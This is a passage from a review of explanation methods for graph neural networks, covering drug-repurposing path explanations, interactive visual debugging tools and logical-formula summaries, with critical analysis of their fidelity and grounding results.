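Huang and colleagues tested GraphMask's scores by removing edges. They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which shows how well the model ranks true treatments above other drugs. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Edges the model could use | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.890 |
| Only those scoring above 0.5 (14.9% of edges) | 0.886 |
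| Only those scoring below 0.5 (85.1% of edges) | 0.628 |

The model did almost as well with only the high-scoring edges, about a seventh of the total, as it did with all of them, and much worse with only the rest. Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations accurately reflect how the model makes its predictions. When they made random changes to the graph, their explainer's scores changed less than those of GNNExplainer and two other methods.

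The test supports GraphMask's selection of edges better than it supports the paths an expert sees. If GraphMask keeps 14.9% of the whole graph, about 1.2 million edges remain, and an expert looks at perhaps a few dozen of them. Nobody tested whether the model would make the same prediction from just the displayed paths. AUPRC also measures how well the model finds true treatments across many drugs and diseases, so it could stay the same even if individual predictions changed. Himmelhuber and colleagues' test of GNNExplainer measured such changes more directly by counting how often the predicted class changed.

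TxGNN also has a component that a path may not show. When a disease has few known treatments, the model borrows information from similar diseases, where similarity depends on how many neighbours, such as proteins and symptoms, two diseases share in the graph. The share of the disease's final vector that comes from the similar diseases is

c = 0.7·e^(−0.7n) + 0.2

where n is the number of known drug links of the type that the model is predicting. With five known treatments, c is about 0.22. With none, which is the case for most of the diseases in the graph, it is 0.9, so nine tenths of the vector comes from other diseases. Some of this can appear in a path, since two diseases that share a protein are only two steps apart. But a path that leads directly from the disease's own protein to the drug could give the impression that the prediction depends mostly on that disease's biology, when the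 model has drawn mainly on its relatives.

### A chain of associations

Huang and colleagues also present three rare diseases for which, in their view, the paths agree with medical evidence. One is Kleefstra syndrome, in which mutations in the gene EHMT1 delay speech and development. TxGNN ranked zolpidem, a sleeping pill, first among the possible treatments. There are reports that zolpidem temporarily improves speech, movement and alertness in some people with severe brain injuries or developmental disorders, although a sleeping pill seems a strange treatment for an underactive brain.

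One of the paths that the tool drew for this prediction was

Kleefstra syndrome – EHMT1 – prefrontal cortex – GABRA1 – zolpidem

The two middle links mean only that both genes are active in the prefrontal cortex, as thousands of genes are. An expert in the study had compared this kind of path to a correlation. Huang and colleagues take the explanation to indicate that zolpidem might improve the function of the prefrontal cortex, but the path would look the same if the drug made the condition worse.

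This problem is general, because most links in the graph record that two things are related, not whether one increases or reduces the other. In another of the three examples, a path connects a rare disorder of water balance to the drug amyl nitrite through heart failure and the gene NPR1. Huang and colleagues argue that amyl nitrite could increase NPR1 activity, which would help the body get rid of excess water. They may be right, but they had to add the direction of the effect from their own medical knowledge. TxGNN predicts both helpful and harmful combinations of drug and disease, and a path like this could accompany either.

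Even so, a path gives an expert something to check, which the highlighted triangle of payment accounts did not. Someone who doubts that a drug acts on a certain protein can look it up, and can reject the path if one of its links is wrong or irrelevant. The hide button makes it easy to remove such paths from view, but if the model ranked a drug highly because of a weak link through a part of the body, hiding that link makes the prediction look better supported than it was. Wang and colleagues hope to use these choices as feedback for training the model. For now, hiding a path changes what the expert sees but not the drug's ranking.

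## What do interactive visual tools for graph networks add?

Some interactive tools, unlike DrugExplorer, let people change the graph and run the model again. Others help them look for patterns across many predictions. Habibi and colleagues list questions that users might have about a GNN: why it made a prediction, why it didn't make a different one, what would happen if the graph changed, what change would produce another result, and which other cases are similar. They also want users to be able to compare explanations across cases and models. A static subgraph mostly answers only the question of why the model made its prediction.

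### Changing the graph and running the model again

In *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, Singh and Mukherjea (2025) use their tool to examine one wrong prediction. The tool displays the graph, GNNExplainer's scores and a map of the node embeddings, which are the vectors that the GNN computes for the nodes. Nodes that the model treats alike have similar vectors, so they tend to appear close together on the map. Users can add or remove nodes and edges, and the tool then updates the predictions and the explanation. They cannot yet edit the features of existing nodes.

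The prediction concerns node 1536 in the citation network Cora, a paper on theory that the model classified as one on neural networks. The diagnosis went like this:

1. GNNExplainer gave the paper's four links scores of 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73. A static drawing would have marked all four about equally.
2. A list of the neighbours showed that all four were theory papers too, but that the model had also classified three of them as neural networks. On the map, node 1536 was close to the neural-network papers.
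3. The user guessed that these neighbours were causing the mistake and removed the link to one of them, node 2580.
4. The prediction changed to "theory", and node 1536 moved towards the theory papers on the map.

Removing a single link was enough to change the prediction, which the four nearly equal scores could not show. The cause is less clear. Singh and Mukherjea take the result as evidence that errors spread from one paper to the next, but neighbours pass on their vectors, not their predicted topics. The papers may instead share some misleading words.

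Removing a link also changes the weight of everything else. In this type of GNN, a paper's own vector has a weight of one fifth in each round if the paper has four links, and one quarter if it has three. Removing any of the other links might therefore have corrected the prediction too. Singh and Mukherjea do not report checking this, although it would have taken only a few clicks. The edit isn't a repair either, because it deleted a genuine citation between two theory papers.

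Some tools propose the edits themselves. Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021) present GNNViz in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* and test it on a model that names the objects in photographs. The model uses a graph in which nodes are labels, such as "person" and "motorcycle", and edges join labels that often occur together. In one photograph, the model missed a handbag and reported a car that was not there. GNNViz proposed a new link from "chair" to "handbag". When the user accepts this link, the model recalculates and finds the handbag.

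The correct labels for this photograph do not include a chair, so the link is hard to understand as a reason. The model also uses the same label graph for every photograph, so a link that corrects one prediction could spoil others. Adding up to five links per photograph raised the model's precision score from 83% to 90% on average, but GNNViz needs the correct labels to choose the links, so nobody would know which ones to add for a new photograph.

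GNNViz can also search for edits that make a prediction worse. For the same photograph, adding a link from "wine glass" to "motorcycle" and removing one from "handbag" to "person" made "wine glass" the top label. This can help someone check how easily an attacker could fool the model.

### Finding errors that have something in common

One wrong prediction may be a fluke, so developers often want to know whether a model makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the GNN with two simpler versions of it, one that uses only the nodes' features and one that uses only the links. If the GNN and the features-only model make the same mistake, the features are a likely cause.

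GNNLens also calculates several properties of each node, such as the share of its neighbours that have the same correct label. It finds the most common label among the closest training nodes in the graph, whose labels the model learned from, and among the five training nodes with the most similar features. Users can filter the errors by any combination of these properties, then inspect individual nodes.

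An expert on the team used GNNLens to study a network of 7,650 camera products from Amazon, in which links join products that the same customers bought. The GNN misclassified 677 products and did worst on category 7. The expert first suspected that this category had too few training examples. But category 0 also had few, and the GNN classified most products in that category correctly.

The most common category among a product's closest training products was right for 355 of the 369 products in category 0, but wrong for 264 of the 331 in category 7. The features did not help much with category 7 either. The features-only model got every training product in that category right and every test product wrong, so it had probably memorised the training examples.

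A subgraph for one product could have shown that its neighbours belonged to other categories, but ruling out the shortage of examples as the main cause required comparing categories. The expert proposed giving mistakes on category 7 more weight during training, but Jin and colleagues do not report whether this worked.

Another expert on the team examined Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers, and filtered for errors that the features seemed to cause. One paper had the label "neural networks", but the GNN predicted "probabilistic methods". Its abstract contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain", which are common in papers on probabilistic methods. The expert looked up the title, "Equivalence of Linear Boltzmann Chains and Hidden Markov Models", read the paper and concluded that the GNN's prediction was correct, not the label. Three neighbouring entries, all titled "Gibbs-Markov Models",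 had the same problem.

This diagnosis is more convincing than the one for node 1536 because the expert could check it against the paper. It depended on readable titles and words, though. If the nodes had been anonymous payment accounts, GNNLens could have shown the same disagreement between the features and the label, but the expert would have found it much harder to decide which was wrong.

### Comparing the graph with the embedding

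*Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the embedding instead of the errors. Its tool, CorGIE, shows the embedding, the graph and the node features side by side. Users can select a cluster of nodes on the map of the embedding and see whether those nodes also have similar neighbours or features. If they do, the model has probably grouped them for a sensible reason.

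CorGIE draws the neighbourhood in columns, with the selected nodes on the left, their direct neighbours in the next box, and nodes two steps away in the box after that. This matches the way message passing works, and it gives horizontal position a meaning that it lacks in most network drawings. However, a node that is one step from one selected node and two steps from another appears only once, in the nearer box. One of the experts who tried CorGIE warned that this could mislead people.

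The tool also measures how different two nodes' neighbourhoods are:

distance = 1 − (neighbours they share) / (neighbours that either has)

Here "neighbours" includes nodes more than one step away, up to the number of rounds of message passing. If two nodes have 12 and 8 neighbours and share 5 of them, they have 15 different neighbours in total, and the distance is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. Pairs that are close in the embedding but far apart by this measure, or the reverse, are worth examining.

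Liu and colleagues used this to check a film recommender with an accuracy above 95%. Its top recommendation for user 5355 was *The Lord of the Rings: The Return of the King*. The user and the film were very close in the embedding, at a distance of 0.05, but their neighbourhood distance was 0.97. The user had watched only two films, and few people had watched either of them as well as the recommended one (five, in the case of *Suicide Squad*).

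The model recommended the same film to user 587, who had watched *Inception* and *The Dark Knight*. Many people had watched both of these and the recommended film, and the neighbourhood distance was 0.72. Liu and colleagues considered this recommendation well supported. But many other recommendations did not make sense to them, so they judged the training unsatisfactory despite the high accuracy.

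CorGIE made the weak evidence for user 5355 easy to see, but the recommendation could still be right, since the user might love the film. Liu and colleagues were testing plausibility, meaning whether the model's behaviour agreed with their own idea of a good reason.

### Counting small patterns in whole graphs

The tools described so far mostly concern predictions about nodes or links. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is for models that classify whole graphs. It describes each graph by how often small connected patterns occur in it. There are two possible patterns with three nodes, six with four and 21 with five, so each graph becomes a list of 29 frequencies.

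Users select a group of graphs, and GNNAnatomy ranks the patterns by how closely their frequency correlates with the model's probability for a class. A scatter plot of many graphs can show that the probability rises or falls as a pattern becomes more common. This partly addresses a limitation of highlighted subgraphs, which cannot express amounts.

One test used artificial graphs that contained either a five-node house or a five-node ring. The triangle that forms the roof of the house had the highest correlation, at 0.79. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the triangle rather than the whole house, since triangles almost never appear elsewhere in the graph. If so, an explainer that marks the entire house would get a perfect plausibility score while overstating what the model uses.

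Frequencies can be confusing, however. In the molecule dataset MUTAG, mutagenic molecules tend to have more rings but a lower ring frequency. The frequency is the share of connected six-node pieces that are rings, and the number of other pieces grows faster than the number of rings as molecules get larger. (Lu and colleagues added the six-node ring to the usual 29 patterns for this test.) Someone who read "low ring frequency" as "few rings" would get the model's behaviour backwards. Lu and colleagues had to build an artificial set of molecules with one to seven rings to work out how to interpret the frequency.

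They also report that GNNAnatomy identified the NO2 group in MUTAG, but they had removed all information about atom types, so the tool had found only a shape that NO2 shares with many other groups of atoms.

GNNAnatomy also estimates how the prediction would change if a pattern disappeared, using a surrogate, a second neural network trained to predict the GNN's output from the pattern frequencies. Lu and colleagues criticise other explainers for using one opaque model to explain another, but their surrogate has the same problem. When they checked it by removing rings from molecules in MUTAG, its probabilities had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the GNN's. But two models can have a higher similarity than that and still predict opposite classes. If one gives two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the other gives them 0.45 and 0.55, their similarity is 0.98. The ranking of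 patterns is more trustworthy because it uses the GNN's own probabilities.

### What happened when people tried the tools

Most of the diagnoses above were the work of the tools' own developers. Only two of the tools have a detailed account of what outsiders did with them:

| Tool | Participants | Procedure | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNLens | 12 people with experience of GNNs | Demonstration, use of the tool, questionnaire | None |
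| CorGIE | 5 GNN researchers | 40-minute demonstration, about 30 minutes of use, interview | None |

The participants in the GNNLens study first saw the Amazon case, then followed the same steps to look for errors themselves. Afterwards they rated statements about the tool from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 4.50 for giving an overview of the data and predictions, 4.25 for helping to identify patterns of errors, and 3.92 for helping to analyse the causes. Ease of learning and use got the lowest score, 3.67. Jin and colleagues do not report how many errors the participants diagnosed correctly, so the ratings show only that people liked the tool and found it somewhat hard to learn.

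CorGIE's participants were also enthusiastic. One called it "much easier than writing Python scripts" to analyse results. But two of the five had discussed the design with the team months earlier, and four needed help with a menu that controls which neighbours a selection includes.

One session did produce a discovery. A researcher who had used Cora for years looked for the first time at a group of misclassified papers on the border between topics. The papers belonged to several topics, but most of their neighbours belonged to just one. The researcher concluded that more training would not help and that the model needed to make better use of the words in the papers. This idea is specific enough for a developer to test, but nobody tested it in the study.

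A controlled experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put wrong labels on 50 papers in a citation network, give half of a group of developers GNNLens and the other half their usual software, and count how many wrong labels each half finds. The researchers would already know which labels are wrong, while most questions about explanations have no known answer to check against.

Singh and Mukherjea report no user study and say one is needed. Lu and colleagues evaluate GNNAnatomy only through case studies and comparisons with other explainers. DrugExplorer is the exception, since its developers compared experts' judgements with and without explanations.

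### A virtual-reality prototype

The virtual-reality prototype by Habibi and colleagues, also untested with users, shows the same explanations as their flat map of hardship in Chicago. A person wearing a headset sees the neighbourhoods as a three-dimensional network and can rotate it, enlarge it, and select several neighbourhoods to compare their links. Thicker, more opaque lines mark the links with higher explanation weights. In their example, the user compares Near North Side, which has the city's lowest hardship score, with Riverdale, which has the highest.

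Habibi and colleagues expect the headset version to support "what if" questions, which their flat map does not. But headset users can only select and explore nodes. They cannot change the graph and run the model again to see what a change would do. Singh and Mukherjea's desktop tool already allows this, so editing seems more important for "what if" questions than the third dimension.

### Who the tools are for

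Brumar, Appleby and colleagues (2023) are unusually clear about who their tool, *RekomGNN*, is for. They worked with engineers who were developing a GNN to recommend data and analyses to a company's analysts. To explain their choice of user, they invent Eduardo, an analyst who needs sales data for a monthly report, and Maya, the engineer whose model will recommend it. RekomGNN is for Maya, and they argue that a single tool for both would serve neither very well because the two have different skills and expectations.

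The network in this project has 211,515 nodes, and no list of correct recommendations exists. RekomGNN therefore helps engineers compare the recommended items, see the probability the model assigns to each one, and score their quality. They can export the scores to improve the model. RekomGNN does not use an explainer, as Habibi and colleagues point out, so it helps people judge the recommendations more than understand how the GNN produced them. Brumar and colleagues evaluated it with machine-learning and software engineers and report that it helped the engineers make qualitative assessments.

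GNNLens, CorGIE and *GNN-VIEW* (2026) are also mainly for people who build or apply GNNs. *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for models of the Earth's climate and oceans, lets developers look on a map for badly specified parts of the graph and measure how the trained model uses the graph's connections. GNNViz is meant for non-experts, but its main example still involves correcting or attacking a model.

People affected by a prediction are rarely named as users of these tools. Habibi and colleagues name AI experts and domain experts as the main users, followed by managers and staff such as data scientists. They do not list affected people, such as the residents of a neighbourhood that receives a hardship score.

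Sun and colleagues do consider how a model treats different groups. They studied a GNN that predicts the professions of 67,796 users of a Slovak social network. Its rate of correct positive predictions differed by about 10 percentage points between users from two groups of regions. Adding 5,000 links between the groups halved the gap, while accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. This analysis can help whoever runs the model, but it doesn't let individual users question a prediction.

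A customer whose payment account a GNN has flagged might well want to know what would change the result. But the bank could not simply let customers edit the graph, because it contains other people's accounts and payments. Many edits would also be useless to the customer, who cannot undo a past payment or choose whom a business partner pays. A tool for customers would have to hide most of the graph and offer only changes they can make.

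## How is a trained graph network summarised as a logical formula?

With an interactive tool, a developer learns what a model does by trying one change at a time. A logical formula is meant to state the model's rule once, for every graph. It combines concepts, which are groups of similar subgraphs treated as one unit, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Two of the rules that a highlighted triangle of payment accounts could not express are easy to write this way:

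triangle ∨ square

triangle ∧ ¬(link to a verified shop)

"Exactly one triangle" is still out of reach, because a formula of this kind records only whether a concept is present, not how often.

Some types of GNN match formulas of modal logic exactly. The methods below instead search for a formula that agrees with a single trained model's predictions as often as possible. The rate of agreement is called the formula's fidelity.

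### GLGExplainer: from local explanations to a formula

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which builds its formula out of many local explanations:

1. An existing explainer, PGExplainer, scores the edges of every graph. Removing the low-scoring edges leaves one or more connected pieces of each graph.
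2. A small second GNN turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
3. GLGExplainer learns a handful of prototypes, which are points among these vectors, and assigns each piece to the nearest one. The pieces around one prototype form a concept.
4. Each graph becomes a row of yes-or-no values, which record whether it contains a piece of each concept.
5. A small network learns to reproduce the GNN's predictions from these rows. Each combination of values that leads to a class becomes a list of conditions joined by "and". The lists are alternatives, joined by "or".

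Steps 2 to 5 are trained together. Two penalties keep every prototype close to at least one piece and every piece close to at least one prototype.

Azzolin and colleagues tested the method on BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 random networks that may contain a house (H), a grid (G) and a wheel (W). A network belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three:

(H ∧ G ∧ ¬W) ∨ (H ∧ W ∧ ¬G) ∨ (G ∧ W ∧ ¬H)

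The GNN learned something slightly different. It was nearly always right about networks with two motifs and usually right about those with one or none, but it put every training network with all three into class 1. Its rule was roughly "at least two", which is shorter because it needs no "not":

(H ∧ G) ∨ (H ∧ W) ∨ (G ∧ W)

GLGExplainer's formula also put networks with all three motifs into class 1, so it described the model's mistake rather than the correct rule. This is good evidence that the formula follows the model. The formula's fidelity on test networks averaged 0.96 over five runs, although none of those networks contained all three motifs.

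The formula the software produced was less tidy than the version with H, G and W. It had six numbered concepts and nine alternatives for class 1, and one concept was a mixture of pieces that contain at least two motifs. Azzolin and colleagues also leave out negated concepts when they print a formula. Concept 3 therefore appears alone as an alternative for class 0, and together with concept 4 as an alternative for class 1. A reader who didn't know this would conclude that a graph with both concepts belongs to both classes.

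The second test used Mutagenicity, the 4,337 molecules on which Ying and colleagues ran GNNExplainer under the name MUTAG. (In the papers on formulas, MUTAG is usually a smaller set of 188 molecules.) GLGExplainer found two concepts, the NO2 group and "others". The formula for mutagenic molecules was

NO2 ∨ (NO2 ∧ others)

which reduces to "contains NO2". Its fidelity was 0.81, so the formula and the GNN disagreed about roughly one molecule in five. The GNN had probably learned other mutagenic groups too, and the formula has no room for them.

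A third dataset came from sensors that recorded who met whom in a hospital ward in Lyon. The GNN classified the person at the centre of a small contact network as a doctor or a nurse. The formula had a fidelity of 0.85 and associated nurses with contacts among nurses and patients, and doctors with contacts among doctors. It is easy to follow because the nodes have familiar roles.

### What does "concept 3" stand for?

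A reader can't understand a formula such as "concept 3 and not concept 1" without knowing which pattern each concept stands for. Linking a concept to its pattern is called grounding. GLGExplainer grounds a concept by showing the piece of graph closest to its prototype, which works only if the other pieces in the group look similar.

Azzolin and colleagues measured this similarity as purity, the share of pieces in a concept that have its most common motif label. They varied the number of concepts on BAMultiShapes and got these results on validation data:

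| Number of concepts | Fidelity | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With two concepts, the method still agreed with the GNN 93% of the time, even though neither concept could have had a clear meaning. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that a person can understand the formula. Azzolin and colleagues considered purity as well as fidelity when they chose six concepts.

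In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) tested the grounding more directly. They replaced each of GLGExplainer's concepts with its representative subgraph and counted the concept as present only if a graph contained that subgraph. A person using drawings of the subgraphs would apply the formula the same way.

| GLGExplainer's fidelity | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
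|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the original groups | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| With one subgraph per concept | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

NCI1 contains 4,110 molecules labelled by their activity against cancer. Fidelity fell on all four datasets. When Armgaan and colleagues looked at random members of the groups, they found quite different subgraphs in the same group and similar ones in groups for opposite classes.

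The table also shows a problem with the original results, since 0.48 on BAMultiShapes is half the 0.96 that Azzolin and colleagues reported. Armgaan and colleagues used a different type of GNN, but they also failed to reproduce the local explanations on which the formulas depend. For Mutagenicity, they found that PGExplainer's published code kept only training molecules with the known NO2 or NH2 groups, which would make NO2 much easier to find. A later team also got low scores for GLGExplainer, and its developers told them that training involves a lot of randomness. The 0.96 therefore seems to depend on starting with unusually good local explanations.

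### Concepts from neurons and computation trees

One way to avoid meaningless concepts is to start with terms that people already understand. Xuanyuan and colleagues did this when they described single neurons with phrases such as "is next to a carbon". Their search builds longer and longer combinations of such terms and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. The score for a description is

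(nodes in both / nodes in either) × share of the neuron's activation on the described nodes

Suppose a neuron is active on 10 atoms, a description matches 10 atoms, and 8 atoms are in both groups. The first part of the score is 8/12. If those 8 atoms account for 90% of the neuron's activation, the score is 8/12 × 0.9 = 0.6.

In a model trained on MUTAG, one NO2 detector scored 0.93, but the other neurons in the explanation of the mutagenic class scored only 0.45 to 0.53. The neurons that mattered most to predictions also tended to score around 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider a score of about 0.5 sufficient for a good explanation, which seems generous for descriptions that match a neuron only about half as well as possible. Interpretability generally fell as training went on. Models trained on MUTAG for 100 and 400 rounds were equally accurate on test data, but the one trained for 100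 rounds had clearly more interpretable neurons.

So the grounding is secure here, but the explanation often matches the model poorly. It also consists of described neurons, each with a weight, rather than one rule per class.

GraphTrail, the method of Armgaan and colleagues, draws its concepts from a GNN's computation trees. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on, with one level below the root for each round of message passing. Nodes with identical trees always get identical vectors, so GraphTrail needs to consider only the distinct trees in the data. There are at most as many of these as there are nodes, far fewer than the number of possible subgraphs.

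It ranks the trees by their Shapley values, based on how well the GNN predicts when it pools only the nodes whose trees are in a chosen set. An evolutionary search then combines the top trees into a formula by mutating and recombining candidates, favouring those that rarely disagree with the GNN and use few symbols. Choosing trees at random instead of by Shapley value lowered fidelity from 0.86 to 0.54 on BAMultiShapes and from 0.72 to 0.55 on Mutagenicity.

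GraphTrail scored 0.87 on BAMultiShapes, 0.82 on MUTAG and 0.72 on the other two datasets, in the same experiment in which GLGExplainer scored 0.48 to 0.74. Its formula for Mutagenicity was also richer than "contains NO2". Chemists have a list of eight groups that together identify 75% of the mutagenic molecules in this dataset. Armgaan and colleagues count six of them in the formula, but two are only possible extensions of structures that GraphTrail found, so four is the safer count.

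Trees are hard to read, so GraphTrail draws the most common neighbourhood that produces each one. This reintroduces the grounding problem, because different neighbourhoods can have the same tree. If all nodes have the same features, a node in a triangle has the same tree as a node in a ring of six, because every node in both shapes has two neighbours. A reader who sees the triangle would not expect a ring of six to have the same effect, but the model computes the same representation for a node in either. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Replacing a drawing with another that has the same tree would not change the fidelity, and they see no easy way to make the explanation both readable and true to the computation.

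GraphTrail's fidelity scores also come from the trees rather than the drawings. Armgaan and colleagues applied a stricter test to GLGExplainer, matching one subgraph per concept, but did not report that test for GraphTrail.

### LogicXGNN: scoring what the reader sees

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes "data-grounded fidelity", which scores the final explanation itself. Its main criticism of earlier methods is that they measured fidelity on internal concepts while showing users something else. Under the new measure, a formula gets credit for a graph only if the graph satisfies the rule for exactly one class and the GNN predicts that class. A graph that satisfies both rules or neither counts as an error, so scores can fall well below 50%.

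| | GLGExplainer: internal → grounded | GraphTrail: internal → grounded | LogicXGNN: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 58% → 31% | 85% → 80% | 83% |
| BBBP | 53% → no rules found | 97% → 50% | 85% |
| Mutagenicity | 62% → 39% | 74% → 66% | 81% |
| NCI1 | 58% → 10% | 69% → 60% | 74% |
| IMDB | 54% → 0% | 67% → 35% | 74% |

(IMDB contains the networks of film actors that Xuanyuan and colleagues also used.) The score dropped on BBBP, a dataset of molecules that may cross from the blood into the brain, because GraphTrail produced a rule for only one class and its drawings were fragments that occur in no molecule in the data. No molecule matched the rule, so all of them were assigned to the other class. Only the molecules that belonged to that class were classified correctly, and the score gives the two classes equal weight.

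GraphTrail's impossible fragments, such as a hydrogen atom inside a ring, came largely from a bug. The code attached atom types to the wrong positions when it converted a tree into a drawing, and a comment in the code marks the faulty assumption as incorrect. GraphTrail's developers told Geng and colleagues that they had redrawn the subgraphs in their paper by hand. Some of GraphTrail's drop may therefore come from this bug rather than from the method. Geng and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that none of its fragments for Mutagenicity were chemically valid. Their results table lists 62% as valid for Mutagenicity and zero only for BBBP.

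LogicXGNN tries to secure the grounding by building its basic terms, called predicates, from neighbourhoods that occur in the training data:

1. It gives every node a code for the shape of its neighbourhood, ignoring the features.
2. A decision tree finds the few entries of the GNN's graph vectors, and the thresholds on them, that best separate the predicted classes. Applying these thresholds to each node's vector gives an on-or-off pattern.
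3. A shape together with a pattern is a predicate. A graph has the predicate if at least one of its nodes matches both.
4. A second decision tree learns to reproduce the GNN's predictions from the predicates. Each path through it becomes one alternative in the formula.
5. If several predicates have the same shape, further decision trees look for differences in the original features, such as the types of atom.

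In a toy example with five graphs, the formula reduces to one predicate, whose shape is a node with two neighbours. The explanation is "class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours, otherwise class 0", which is easy to apply. Two other predicates share a shape and differ only in whether the central node has type A or type B.

Real predicates are more complicated. One from BBBP requires a fixed shape and one of two conditions. In the first, a certain position holds exactly one oxygen atom and at least one of the surrounding bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position holds no oxygen, at least two of the surrounding bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen. LogicXGNN also shows the five most common real fragments that match a predicate, with the share of cases each one covers. These fragments are more informative than a single representative, and a chemist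 could check the predicate against a molecule, but it is only one symbol in a longer formula.

The comparison in the table somewhat favours LogicXGNN. A concept from GLGExplainer or GraphTrail counted as present only if the graph contained its one subgraph. A LogicXGNN predicate could also count if the neighbourhood satisfied the learned conditions on its features. Geng and colleagues also report the best result across several sizes of decision tree. They are right that a user needs the feature conditions as well as a picture, but a fair test of the drawings alone would probably have produced a smaller gap.

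On the Mutagenicity dataset, 67% of LogicXGNN's explanatory subgraphs recurred in all three runs with different random seeds, compared with 40% for GLGExplainer and 38% for GraphTrail. The seeds also changed how the GNN was trained, so some of the variation may come from real differences between the trained GNNs.

Even grounded fidelity can be high when the GNN is inaccurate. With two other types of GNN, LogicXGNN reached 100% on BAMultiShapes, but those GNNs were only 47.5% accurate. GraphTrail also had a perfect score for a model that was 50% accurate. A GNN that gives every graph the same answer would produce these figures, and its formula would only need to state that answer.

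### Rules that add up to the model's scores

A GNN with four classes gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. A set of logical formulas, one for each class, can match that prediction without showing how close the other classes' scores were. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) presents TreeX, a method that tries to reproduce all the scores.

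TreeX groups similar node vectors within each graph and turns each group into a subgraph, made of the edges that the nodes' neighbourhoods share. It then clusters these subgraphs across the training data to get its concepts. Its rules have the form "(A or B) and (C or not D)", and each rule has its own vector, which TreeX calculates from the vectors of its concepts. The scores for a graph are

scores = φ(Σ wᵣ·zᵣ·eᵣ)

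where eᵣ is the vector of rule r, zᵣ is how strongly the rule holds in the graph, wᵣ is a learned weight, and φ is the GNN's own final classifier, which TreeX leaves unchanged. The rules replace only the step in which the GNN would have pooled its node vectors.

Lu and colleagues converted TreeX's scores to probabilities and measured how closely they matched the GNN's. If the GNN gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and TreeX gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the match is 80%. They also tested versions of TreeX with parts removed. They built BA-Neg, an artificial dataset with four classes, some of which depend on the absence of a motif.

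| Match with the GNN's probabilities | BAMultiShapes | BA-Neg | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeX | 80% | 92% | 79% | 76% |
| Without "not" | 71% | 72% | 80% | 73% |
| Weighted concepts, no rules | 56% | 51% | 68% | 64% |

The bottom row is the best evidence here for using logic, because a weighted list of important concepts did much worse than rules that combine the concepts, on both artificial and real data. Allowing the rules to use "not" helped a lot on the artificial datasets but, by this measure, hardly at all on the molecules.

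A developer can also delete one rule and see how the scores change. Removing the most important rule for a graph typically lowered the score of the predicted class and raised the scores of the other classes. But the rule is deleted from TreeX's reconstruction, not from the GNN, so the test shows that the rule matters to the explanation. How strongly it suggests that the GNN relies on the same pattern depends on how good the reconstruction is.

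Lu and colleagues report that TreeX's top class matched the GNN's on 89% of BAMultiShapes networks, 80% of Mutagenicity molecules and 74% of NCI1 molecules. They compare these figures with LogicXGNN's and call the two measures equivalent, which is doubtful. They copied the other methods' results from Geng and colleagues' paper rather than running those methods on the same trained GNNs. TreeX also detects concepts by comparing vectors rather than by searching for a particular subgraph, so its scores are closer to the internal fidelity that Geng and colleagues criticise.

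A weighted sum is also harder for a reader to apply than a formula with a yes-or-no answer, since several rules may hold at once and support different answers. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) instead distils the GNN into a separate model based on logic, while *GnnXemplar* puts its rules into words.

### How long does the formula have to be?

A longer formula can cover more of a model's behaviour but is harder to read. Azzolin and colleagues used as few concepts as they could, citing the psychologist George Miller's work on how little people can hold in mind at once. In GraphTrail, fidelity rose with the number of trees available to the formula and levelled off at about 50 trees for most datasets. LogicXGNN lets the user limit the depth of the decision tree. Geng and colleagues report that shallow trees can give fairly high fidelity, but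 some of the rules in their paper are very long.

Formulas for the BAMultiShapes dataset can be much longer than necessary. "At least two of the three motifs" can be written as three short alternatives, but at a depth of five, LogicXGNN's rule for class 0 has ten, using 14 predicates with names like p280 and p4495. Geng and colleagues match two pairs of predicates to "house and wheel" and "wheel and grid", and say that the complete rule appears at a depth of ten. Someone who didn't already know about the three motifs would be unlikely to find them in such a rule.

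Some of this length is unnecessary. Part of the printed rule for non-mutagenic molecules is

(¬p2 ∧ ¬p20 ∧ ¬p1) ∨ (¬p2 ∧ ¬p20 ∧ p1)

The two alternatives differ only in whether p1 is present, so the expression reduces to ¬p2 ∧ ¬p20. A reader who studied the fragments for p1 would be wasting time. Decision trees easily produce such redundant conditions when they split a group whose two halves get the same prediction.

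The rule for class 1 in IMDB has eight alternatives, the longest with ten terms. It can be rewritten so that each predicate occurs only once:

¬p0 ∧ (p274 ∨ p267 ∨ p268 ∨ (¬p16 ∧ (p270 ∨ p276 ∨ p333 ∨ p278 ∨ p282)))

The shortened formula has exactly the same fidelity as the printed version and is far easier to apply. A plot of readability against fidelity should therefore use simplified formulas, since the depth of a tree or the number of alternatives can make a rule look much more complex than it is. Even the short version has ten predicates, though, and the reader has to look up the neighbourhood each one stands for.

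### Rules and subgraphs on knowledge graphs

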